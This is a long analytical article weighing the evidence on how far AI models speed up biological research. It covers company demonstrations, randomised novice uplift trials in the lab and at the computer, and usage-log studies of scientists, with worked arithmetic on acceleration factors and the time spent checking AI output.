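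Readers can ask four questions of any such demonstration, and these three give quite different answers.

| | Cloning | Protein binders | Genome-wide study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task? | OpenAI and its partner, Red Queen Bio | Anthropic | Anthropic, from work by users of its model |
| What was the comparison? | The standard procedure | Typical success rates and past competition entries | An estimate of "months" |
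| Did the result count human setup and checking time? | No | No | Not stated |
| Did it count failed attempts? | Largely | Yes, for all designs delivered | Not stated |

### Who chose the task

OpenAI picked cloning partly because each experiment takes only a day or two and success is easy to count. Anthropic picked mostly well-studied proteins so it could compare its results with published ones. These are sensible choices for a first test, but they favour the models, because much biological research involves slower experiments and vaguer goals.

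The choice of targets can also change the overall success rate. In the binder study, 72 of 90 designs worked against one protein and none of 90 against another, and the models' software gave little indication of which targets would fail. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later reported a success rate of nearly 50% for Mythos 5.1 across 12 targets. Dropping the three least successful targets from the earlier study would alone raise its rate from 27% to 32%. The newer model is probably better, since 50% is well above 32%, but the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

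### What the model was compared with

OpenAI compared the final cloning procedure with the one it started from. To measure uplift, it would have needed a second group of scientists to try to improve the procedure without GPT-5, using the same number of experiments. GPT-5 proposed 44 versions of the step that joins the DNA and 13 versions of the step in which bacteria take it up. The joining step contributed a 2.6-fold gain. The uptake step contributed a 36-fold gain, from a simple change in how scientists handle the bacteria. OpenAI acknowledges that others had reported a similar idea, and skilled scientists might also have found it in 13 attempts.

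Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives a typical success rate of 10–15% for binder designs, calculated from a public collection of designs by many teams. A comparison on six targets from past design competitions is fairer, because the same laboratory tested the competition entries and Claude's designs. Claude's success rate was higher on four targets and not clearly different on the other two. On one of those four, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries.

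Even here the two sides had different resources. Claude's reading list included reports or results from four of the competitions. Claude could also spend up to $10,000 per target on computing, which Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes as more than the vast majority of protein designers have. Shanehsazzadeh did not run a matched campaign with human experts and does not claim that Claude would beat experts who had the same tools and budget.

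*Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026) includes a human comparison. A senior scientist got a hit rate of 5.1% alone and 9.3% with an AI agent, and the combined approach used about 58% of the computing budget. The agent did worse alone than with the scientist. Measuring uplift requires this kind of comparison, but this one involved only one scientist, and the hits were software predictions. Such predictions depend heavily on the software's settings, and a variant of the combined approach appeared to reach 33% under different settings.

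A chemistry example from Anthropic's August post shows how much the baseline matters. Claude took 23 minutes to process a measurement that chemists use to confirm a molecule's structure. Anthropic says analysing a sample by hand usually takes 30 to 60 minutes, but the laboratory's records showed about two minutes of hands-on processing for this type of measurement. The laboratory's finished report on the sample took four days, most of which it spent on other things. Claude was therefore about 11 times slower than the hands-on processing, or about 250 times faster than the wait for the report.

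Biomni's "months" could also mean either calendar time or working time. If a study takes two calendar months, 20 minutes is over 4,000 times faster. If the analyst works on it for only 40 hours in that time, the acceleration factor is 120. Anthropic doesn't give a measured baseline or specify how much of the usual data cleaning and interpretation the 20 minutes covered. The 20 minutes also excludes recruiting the participants and reading their DNA.

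### Human time and failed attempts

The headline numbers leave out a great deal of human work. Scientists carried out every cloning experiment behind the 79-fold result. For the binder study, Anthropic's staff wrote about 16,000 words of instructions and revised much of the text over a series of test campaigns. They also set up the computing accounts and ordered the proteins, and the wet-lab testing took weeks. Other laboratories can avoid repeating some of this work by reusing the instructions, which Anthropic published.

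The binder study's main strength is its reporting of failures. Shanehsazzadeh reports every design the models delivered, including those from campaigns in which nothing worked, and excludes only one target, which clumped during testing and gave no usable measurements. The totals do leave out the test campaigns used to refine the instructions, though. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two testing laboratories, did not know which model had designed which protein. OpenAI was also fairly open. It measured each proposed change once, then reported that many of the gains shrank when it retested the eight best versions of the joining step. It confirmed the final result in three independent experiments. For Biomni, Anthropic describes one successful run but does not give the number of attempts.

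Checking results and rerunning failures can remove most of an apparent speedup. Suppose an analysis takes a scientist 40 hours by hand and an AI system 20 minutes, which is an acceleration factor of 120. If the scientist needs eight hours to check each result, and half the results are wrong and need another run, then each usable result takes two runs and two checks on average, or nearly 17 hours. The real acceleration factor is 2.4. The AI system would still be valuable, but the scientist would gain more from halving the checking time than from making the AI a hundred times faster.

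### Why a hundredfold gain may save only 2%

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, including 20 hours for one data analysis. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, the analysis takes 12 minutes and the project takes 980.2 hours. Even if the analysis took no time, the project would still take 980 hours, so speeding up the analysis can save at most 2%. If the scientist spends ten hours checking the result, the saving falls to about 1%.

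In general, if a task takes up a share *p* of project time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

| Task's share of project time | Task 10x faster | Task 100x faster | Task takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02x | 1.02x | 1.02x |
| 20% | 1.22x | 1.25x | 1.25x |
| 50% | 1.82x | 1.98x | 2x |

The share of project time a task takes usually matters much more than whether AI speeds it up tenfold or a hundredfold. If a scientist does every step alone and in sequence, eliminating a task that takes 2% of the time would let them complete at most about 2% more projects a year. Throughput could rise more if the task were a bottleneck, but acceleration factors don't measure this. That is a problem for models of the research process that use these factors as inputs.

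The same arithmetic applies to binders. If a specialist needed four weeks to design them and a laboratory needed four more to test them, a model that finished the designs in a day would make the design step 28 times faster. The whole round would shrink from eight weeks to just over four, making it about 1.9 times faster. Developing a drug from a binder would take much longer, and Shanehsazzadeh did not test whether any of the proteins had a useful biological effect.

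Improving the designs could save more time than producing them faster. If none of the designs binds, the laboratory may have to spend another eight weeks on a second round. Avoiding that round would save twice as much time as eliminating the specialist's four weeks of design work. To measure that gain, researchers would have to count how many rounds laboratories need with and without the model.

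## Randomised trials in biology

Three studies published between December 2025 and February 2026 included a control group that did the same work without AI, which the company demonstrations lacked. All three recruited novices with little or no laboratory experience, because the researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI could help an amateur do something dangerous. But many of the skills they tested, such as growing cells and joining pieces of DNA, are ones that a student who joins a biology laboratory also has to learn.

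### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest of the three trials took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that they randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

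Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. For each task they received a goal but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask anyone for help, in person or online. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with safety classifiers switched off. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

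The trial had five tasks. The three "core" tasks were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (cloning) and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. The other two were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

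| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

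The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

This result surprised many experts. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups found the tasks much harder than expected. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that with only nine finishers in total, one or two lucky people could have changed the result. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

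Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. Their estimate from this model is that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% chance that it is above 1.

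The ratio of 1.42 is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less weight than a result from an analysis planned in advance, because Hong and colleagues chose this analysis afterwards. The effect is also smaller than the ratio may suggest. If 12% of people complete a task without AI, a ratio of 1.42 means that five more people in a hundred succeed with it.

### Getting further without finishing more often

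The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.025), but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The AI group's average time to succeed at cell culture was also about six days shorter, at 33 days instead of 39. This average counts everyone who never succeeded as having taken the full 53 days, so it depends on how many people succeeded as well as how quickly they did so. For example, if everyone who succeeds in a 50-day study does so on day 20, a group in which half succeed averages 35 days, and a group in which 70% succeed averages 29. The second average is six days lower only because more people succeeded.

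Some of the gain was probably speed, though. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. Those who succeeded typically needed three attempts with AI and four without. Fewer failed attempts would help any laboratory, since each one uses up materials and days of cell growth.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people passed each one. The AI group had a higher pass rate on every step except the last step of cloning.

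People with AI got further at almost every stage but did not finish more often. This can happen because finishing requires passing every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose a procedure has six steps and a novice has a 60% chance of passing each. About 22% of novices will pass the first three steps and 5% will pass all six. If AI raises the chance to 70% on the first three steps and doesn't change the rest, the share who get halfway rises to 34% and the share who finish rises to 7%. In a group of 77 people, that is about ten more at the halfway point and two more at the end. A trial might detect the difference at the halfway point but would almost certainly miss the one at the end.

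The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who passes the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that gets an early lead will tend to keep it even if AI helped only at the start. Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, which suggests a benefit but leaves room for reasonable doubt.

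The primary endpoint also depended on very few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. Even allowing for that rule, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks if success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production. The actual figures were 5% and 7%, so the same people tended to succeed at all three tasks, and they may well have been the people who needed AI least.

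A new student in an ordinary laboratory has to learn skills similar to those in the trial, but can usually ask the person at the next bench for help. Without AI, the student would do better than the trial's control group, so AI would probably add less. But a student with a supervisor is less likely to waste a week on bad advice from a model.

### What observers saw at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues watched their participants much more closely. The threefold uplift in their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos was based only on first attempts. Participants could try a second time, and a laboratory test then checked whether their bacteria had made the intended protein. The uplift differs depending on whether it is calculated from first attempts, from both attempts, or from the test results.

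| Measure of success | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Finished within two attempts, and the test found the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

The control group also had more than the internet, because an expert stepped in when participants got stuck.

The observations of how volunteers used the models are more useful than the success rates. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and talk, because they expected beginners to prefer spoken instructions. Volunteers found it distracting. Some disliked the voice or the constant questions, and most ended up relying on text. The model also kept generating instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, which the researchers called the "red-button" problem.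 This seemed to stop when they switched to a text-based model, o1, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers running studies of this kind should look for the mechanisms of uplift and worry less about statistical significance. They argue that running a large trial on every new model is impractical because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and AI systems change too quickly. They propose instead splitting a procedure into segments, having every participant attempt each segment even after failing an earlier one, and recording each mistake. Researchers could then build a benchmark from the points where AI helps or misleads people, and run it cheaply on new models.

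Closely observing ten people is a good way to find out how AI helps, but a large trial is needed to show whether the average person gains anything. Expert judgement is a poor substitute for one, since the experts who made forecasts for the Active Site trial wrongly expected AI to more than double the success rate. Close observation and large trials work best together. Active Site kept its participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, which later showed something that the success rates did not.

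### Much larger gains at the computer

The third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that involved no laboratory work. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours. Participants worked either with several AI models or with only the internet.

The study was only partly randomised. Ten people without a scientific background, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, to do the longer coding tasks either with or without AI. Alternating is a reasonable way to compare people with themselves, but ten people is a small sample, however many questions they answer.

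Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer.

Some individual gains were bigger. The average score rose from 5% to 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions that Anthropic also uses, and from 17% to 78% on a coding task about designing DNA fragments.

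Novices with AI also outscored human experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the virology test, the experts averaged 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could spend up to an hour and a half. The experts also worked without AI, so the comparison doesn't measure how much AI would have helped them.

The models often did better alone than with novices. On a set of questions about molecular biology techniques, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research questions, the scores were 42% and 61%. Vaccaro and colleagues' second ratio, which compares the combination with the better of its two parts, would be about 0.5 for the first set and 0.7 for LAB-Bench.

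This seems to be partly because novices did not know when to trust the models. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. People with AI were also overconfident, scoring about 45% when they said they were 100% sure, though people without it were more overconfident.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The difference is weak evidence that people can add something to the model's work, because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers on that set early.

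The longest task was the only one on which AI did not help. In a virology design exercise lasting up to 13 hours, people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI lost much of its advantage because everyone had been given the main scientific paper on the subject, so the internet group did not have to find it. The result is shaky because only about 15 people did the task, some models refused to help, and the instructions accidentally left out a required section. It is still relevant to working scientists, who have usually read the main papers too.

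### Why the computer and bench results differ

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit, while Hong and colleagues found at most a modest one. Novices in both studies used much the same models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference cannot be explained by one study using newer AI.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a task or watching someone else do it. A model can describe how to handle cells without contaminating them, but a novice may still be unable to do it. The Active Site trial provides some support for this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have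 helped. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* says that working scientists also report less help from AI in the laboratory.

But tacit knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AI gave the clearest benefit in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and experienced observation, and did worst on cloning, which begins with a problem that people can solve entirely on a computer.

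Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), went back to the transcripts and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. In the cloning task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. But many of them had also requested wrong ones, and then used those at the bench.

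By their last attempt, only 29 of the 77 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. So the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 ÷ 29), rather than 21% (12 ÷ 56). The models had often given bad advice on the kind of step where one would expect them to help most.

Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, a success rate of 32% compared with 18% in the internet group. That is an optimistic guess, because the people who ended up with a good plan were probably also more capable at the bench. Still, better advice alone might have turned AI's worst task into one of its best.

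The two studies also differed in how hard it was to ask a model a good question. Zhang and colleagues gave participants expert-written questions that already contained the relevant details and technical terms, so participants could pass them to a model almost unchanged. In the laboratory study, participants had to notice that something was wrong and describe it, often without knowing the right words. They could have photographed their cells and asked whether they looked healthy, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2025 handled poor questions much worse than models from 2026 did.

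The training and the amount of practice may have mattered too, but the evidence is ambiguous. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture. That could mean more use doesn't help, or that people who were stuck had more reason to ask it for help.

An answer also helps less in the laboratory than on a test. On most of the computer tasks, the answer was the finished product and each question counted separately. In the laboratory, the answer is the start of several days of work, and one mistake can ruin all of it.

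Finally, the internet probably helps novices more with bench work than with Zhang and colleagues' questions, which leaves less room for AI to improve their results. Novices without AI got only about 5% of those questions right. Growing cells, however, is a standard technique that thousands of people have filmed and explained, and more than half of the internet group learned to do it without AI or a teacher. Much of the work in an ordinary laboratory is also standard, so AI has to be more useful than a good video to speed it up.

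### Trained scientists, their own projects and current models

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned trained biologists to do lab work with or without AI. The closest evidence is from Anthropic's safety testing, in which biologists with PhDs did better with its models than with the internet alone. But they were writing plans for dangerous scenarios, and nobody carried out the plans.

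AI might help trained scientists more or less than it helps novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, which their participants found hardest. A biologist who clones DNA every month would probably have noticed that a model had picked the wrong pieces, but might also have picked the right ones in ten minutes without help. The trial provides little evidence either way. Prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with cell culture, but 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so there were hardly any experienced people to compare.

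My best guess would be that trained scientists gain less on routine techniques and more on unfamiliar ones, but no trial has tested this.

Cost helps explain the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that such studies are expensive and slow to design and run, even with novices. Trained biologists would cost more per hour than undergraduates, and few can leave their own work for eight weeks. Active Site has proposed repeating the trial with other groups, such as PhD students.

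The trials also used older models. Los Alamos used o1, and the other two studies used models from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back the cloning task, so repeating the trial today could well show more uplift.

A small trial outside biology suggests how much difference a newer model can make. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a machine-learning program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both released that year. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours of work as the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

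Even a trial with current models and experienced biologists could miss much of AI's effect on research speed if it set them the same kind of task. In all three studies, someone else had chosen the goal and knew what a successful result would be. Biologists working on their own projects have to decide which experiments are worth doing, and they may save more time by dropping a bad idea than by carrying it out faster. If the endpoint is the number of completed procedures, a dropped experiment counts as a failure.

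## Usage records and surveys of scientists

AI companies hold records of what working scientists do with AI on their own projects, whereas the biology trials gave novices a fixed task. In autumn 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of such records, along with a survey. None of the studies has a control group, so their figures for time saved rely on scientists' own guesses at how long the work would have taken without AI.

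### The samples and the companies behind them

Google's dataset is the largest. Codreanu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, Google DeepMind or the research group MIT FutureTech, started with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's language model. They used one classifier to remove schoolwork and anything unrelated to a job, a filter to keep occupations in which research is common, and another classifier to pick out the scientific work. They also listed more than 2,600 specialised models, each built for one kind of scientific task, such as predicting a protein's structure. The survey covered 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

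Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), led by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff, covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, about 129,000 in Claude's general interfaces and 78,000 in Claude Code. All came from consumer plans, so the study misses scientists whose employers buy business accounts. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that they were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. This makes the survey the most relevant of the three to biology.

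OpenAI's study is smaller but follows known individuals. Liao and colleagues analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, including biology. All had joined a programme that gives researchers free access to an advanced version of ChatGPT, and 251 also answered a survey.

Each company studied its own product and has an interest in showing that scientists find it useful. Two employees and a paid contractor wrote OpenAI's report. All three leaders of Google's study work for Google or Google DeepMind. Outsiders cannot rerun the analyses because the companies hold the conversation data, although Anthropic has begun to let a few research groups query its records.

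The findings still have value despite the conflict of interest. All three studies report results that are unflattering to the models, such as how much time scientists spend correcting them, or how little they use them for the work they consider most important. Those results deserve more trust than the flattering ones.

The choice of participants is probably a bigger problem than the conflict of interest. Google recruited its respondents through online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may have been overrepresented. Only 7% of respondents said they used AI rarely or never. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 global survey in which 42% of researchers did not use AI tools in their work. Growth in AI use must explain some of that gap, since the share of users had risen from 37% to 58% in the year before, but the recruiting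 probably explains some of it too.

OpenAI's participants had all signed up for free ChatGPT. The averages in these studies therefore come from fairly keen users and would overstate the gain to a typical biologist even if everyone had answered accurately.

### Sorting conversations that nobody reads

Scientists' conversations with AI contain unpublished data and ideas, so the companies used software to read them. Anthropic had a language model decide whether each session was scientific research and then assign it to a field, subfield and task. The researchers kept only the labels. They took the list of tasks from Althoff's *SciNet* (2026), a public dataset that divides science into 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks.

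Anthropic tested this classifier on 5,000 invented transcripts whose correct labels it already knew. The classifier chose the right field for 83% of them, the right subfield for 74% and the right task for 69% (박, 2026, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of the study). Half of the transcripts still contained the wording of their label, which made them easier to classify. On the other half, task accuracy was 64%.

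The classifier got a third of the labels wrong, but this matters less for broad totals because many of the mistakes presumably confuse one task with a similar one in the same category. When Anthropic repeated the analysis with only the sessions the classifier was confident about, the main correlations changed by no more than 0.04.

Classifier errors affect small categories more. Suppose 2% of sessions are about forming hypotheses, and the classifier correctly labels 70% of these but also gives that label to 1% of all other sessions. The study would then report a share of 2.4%, which is close to the truth, but four in ten of the sessions with that label would be about something else. Any finding from these sessions about how scientists form hypotheses with AI would be based partly on unrelated conversations.

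OpenAI's team also saw only labels, so nobody could check the classifications by reading the messages. Outside researchers raised this limitation, among others, in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese report on the study. Anthropic (2026), describing the tool it opened to outside groups, warns that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

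The companies also count use differently. OpenAI works out how each scientist's messages are divided among uses and then averages across scientists, while Anthropic counts sessions, so heavy users weigh more. For example, if one scientist sends 1,000 messages about code and nine others send ten each about reading, code accounts for 92% of all messages but only 10% of the average scientist's use. This is one reason the two companies' percentages should not be compared directly.

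### Desk work and bench work

The most useful part of Anthropic's study compares how often scientists use Claude for each kind of work with how much of their research time that work takes.

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
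| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Four other categories together | 20.7% | 18.6% | 20.3% |

Writing's share of Claude sessions is twice its share of research time, and drafting manuscripts is the most common task in both products. Data gathering's share of sessions is well under half its share of research time. This category includes most wet-lab work, but also purely digital tasks such as collecting data online, which people may well bring to Claude more often than the time spent on them would suggest.

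The time column is only an estimate, because Althoff and a collaborator built the dataset with a language model, though they checked it against thousands of papers and published laboratory protocols. The column also leaves out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which make up an estimated 63% of a researcher's hours in the dataset.

Anthropic then used a language model again to rank all the tasks by how well AI should be able to do them. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data or running a statistical test, appeared in Claude about twice as often as their share of research time would predict, and in Claude Code about four times as often. Scientists hardly used either product for the bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical work. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the example of purifying mixtures in a laboratory.

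According to the same article, hands-on tasks take up 38% to 41% of working hours in biomedicine, chemistry, materials science and agriculture, compared with about 4% in most other fields. A language model can therefore help with far fewer of a biologist's working hours than an economist's.

Use within biology is uneven for the same reason. Computational biologists were among the heaviest users for their number, while researchers in fields that depend on the laboratory or the clinic used Claude less than their numbers would predict. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code.

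Anthropic's safeguards may also have lowered the figures for biology. During those two months, Anthropic still routed requests about virology and molecular design from its strongest public models to a weaker one. Biologists who expect this may take their questions elsewhere or stop asking. The study can't separate work that AI does badly from work that Anthropic restricts.

OpenAI's results look similar. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), another Chinese summary.

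However, chatbot records miss a lot of what AI does for biologists. The scientists in Google's survey said they used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use language models for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models to make predictions, generate data and classify things, with little overlap between the two. A laboratory that saves months by predicting a protein's shape might barely appear in the records of Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT.

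### Ideas, which scientists value most

When Anthropic asked scientists which activities matter most to the results of their research, they ranked ideas and hypotheses first and data gathering second. Both make up a smaller share of AI use than that ranking would suggest. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's explanations include that gathering data is often physical, and that scientists may prefer to think of ideas themselves or may consider current AI poor at it. Anthropic also says that some of the thinking probably happens during sessions that the classifier labels as something else, such as an analysis that leads to a new question.

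In OpenAI's data, 68% of scientists had sent at least three messages about developing research ideas, which gives some support to the last explanation. Scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea in about 36% of these messages, supplied a specific question to work on in 35%, and asked it to propose the questions in 23%. Developing ideas can therefore account for a small share of messages and still be a normal part of how most scientists use ChatGPT.

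Usage also varies by product. Ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions in Claude Science, a version for researchers that Anthropic released in June 2026, which is slightly more than their share of research time. Sessions there were also about 5.6 times as likely to involve working out how a protein and a drug molecule bind. Anthropic estimates that the work in one session would take a person 10.3 hours, more than twice the figure for ordinary Claude. Some of that difference presumably arises because people who choose a specialist product have harder problems to begin with.

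None of this measures whether the ideas were good. Liao told reporters that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas reach a final paper. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, worries that AI will draw researchers toward the same fashionable topics. Google's survey lends her worry a little support, because respondents reported a tilt toward safer questions.

High use is not evidence of high uplift either. A scientist may use AI to save a minute on each of fifty emails and a week on one analysis. Failure can also produce more messages than success, because a scientist may ask once if the model gets an analysis right the first time, but ten times if it keeps getting it wrong. The records show fairly well where AI could be having an effect, but all three companies had to ask people how large the effect was.

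### Hours saved and hours spent checking

The figure that news reports repeated most comes from Google's survey, which found that scientists save nearly seven hours a week and put most of that time back into research. Campus Technology points out that this average covers only the scientists who reported a net saving. If one scientist in five had saved nothing, the average across everyone would be 5.6 hours.

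Codreanu told Hall that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. The typical scientist in this group therefore loses a little under a quarter of the saved time to checking.

Suppose a biologist spends a 45-hour work week entirely on research and saves seven hours with AI. Checking the AI's output takes a quarter of the time saved, which leaves a net saving of 5.25 hours. The same work now takes 39.75 hours, so if the biologist fills the remaining time with more of it, weekly output rises by 13% (45 ÷ 39.75 = 1.13).

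For this biologist, 13% is an upper limit. Output would rise that much only if none of the saved time went to rest or meetings, the extra hours were as productive as the old ones, and no microscope, budget or animal facility was already fully used. If one is, the extra output could be zero.

Other assumptions change the figure, but not by a large amount. Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life* found an average working week of 52 hours in an undated survey of 347 readers of *The Scientist*, which would lower the gain to 11%. Respondents asked about savings may already have subtracted the time spent checking, in which case the full seven hours count and the gain is 18%.

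The gain could be larger for a professor who does little research. In Althoff's dataset, teaching and other duties take up an estimated 63% of a professor's time, which leaves about 16.5 hours of a 45-hour week for research. If AI saved 5.25 hours of paperwork and lesson preparation, and all of that time went to research, the professor would have nearly a third more research hours. AI's biggest contribution to a professor's research might therefore be help with other work, such as writing exam questions.

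OpenAI's respondents gave much more positive answers. They estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. The ratio was highest for research software (2.83) and lowest for research administration (1.35).

If AI made a scientist's whole 45-hour week go 1.9 times as fast, the same work would have taken 85 hours without it, so AI would be saving 40 hours a week, far more than the seven in Google's survey. The two survey results could both be right if the ratio applies only to work done with AI. A scientist who spends 7.8 hours a week on such work, and would otherwise have needed 14.8, does it 1.9 times as fast and saves seven hours, although the acceleration factor sounds far more impressive.

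The time needed to check and correct answers was also the most common complaint in OpenAI's survey, where 45% of respondents listed it as a difficulty. In the messages themselves, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, on average, by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. The share was 38% for writing and 34% for research software.

Follow-up messages are a poor measure of verification time. A scientist may ask for a third version of a paragraph just to polish a good draft, or accept the wrong statistical test without following up. Checks outside the conversation, such as looking up a reference or repeating a measurement, leave no record. However, Liao and colleagues found that, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed greater expertise. If those follow-ups reflect checking, AI may save less time on difficult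 work than its speed suggests.

Checking AI output probably takes more work in biology than in most fields. Codreanu contrasts it with mathematics, where formal rules can settle whether a proof is right. To find out whether a prediction about a protein's function is right, a laboratory has to build the protein and test it in a living system. A laboratory that saves an hour on the prediction could then have to spend weeks verifying it.

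### More hypotheses than experiments

In Google's survey, about 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

A growing backlog is what one would expect if AI speeds up thinking and writing but not lab work, as in the microscope example. But the survey has no comparison group, and a backlog can also grow because a grant ran out or a technician left. A quarter of the scientists also reported that their backlog had shrunk.

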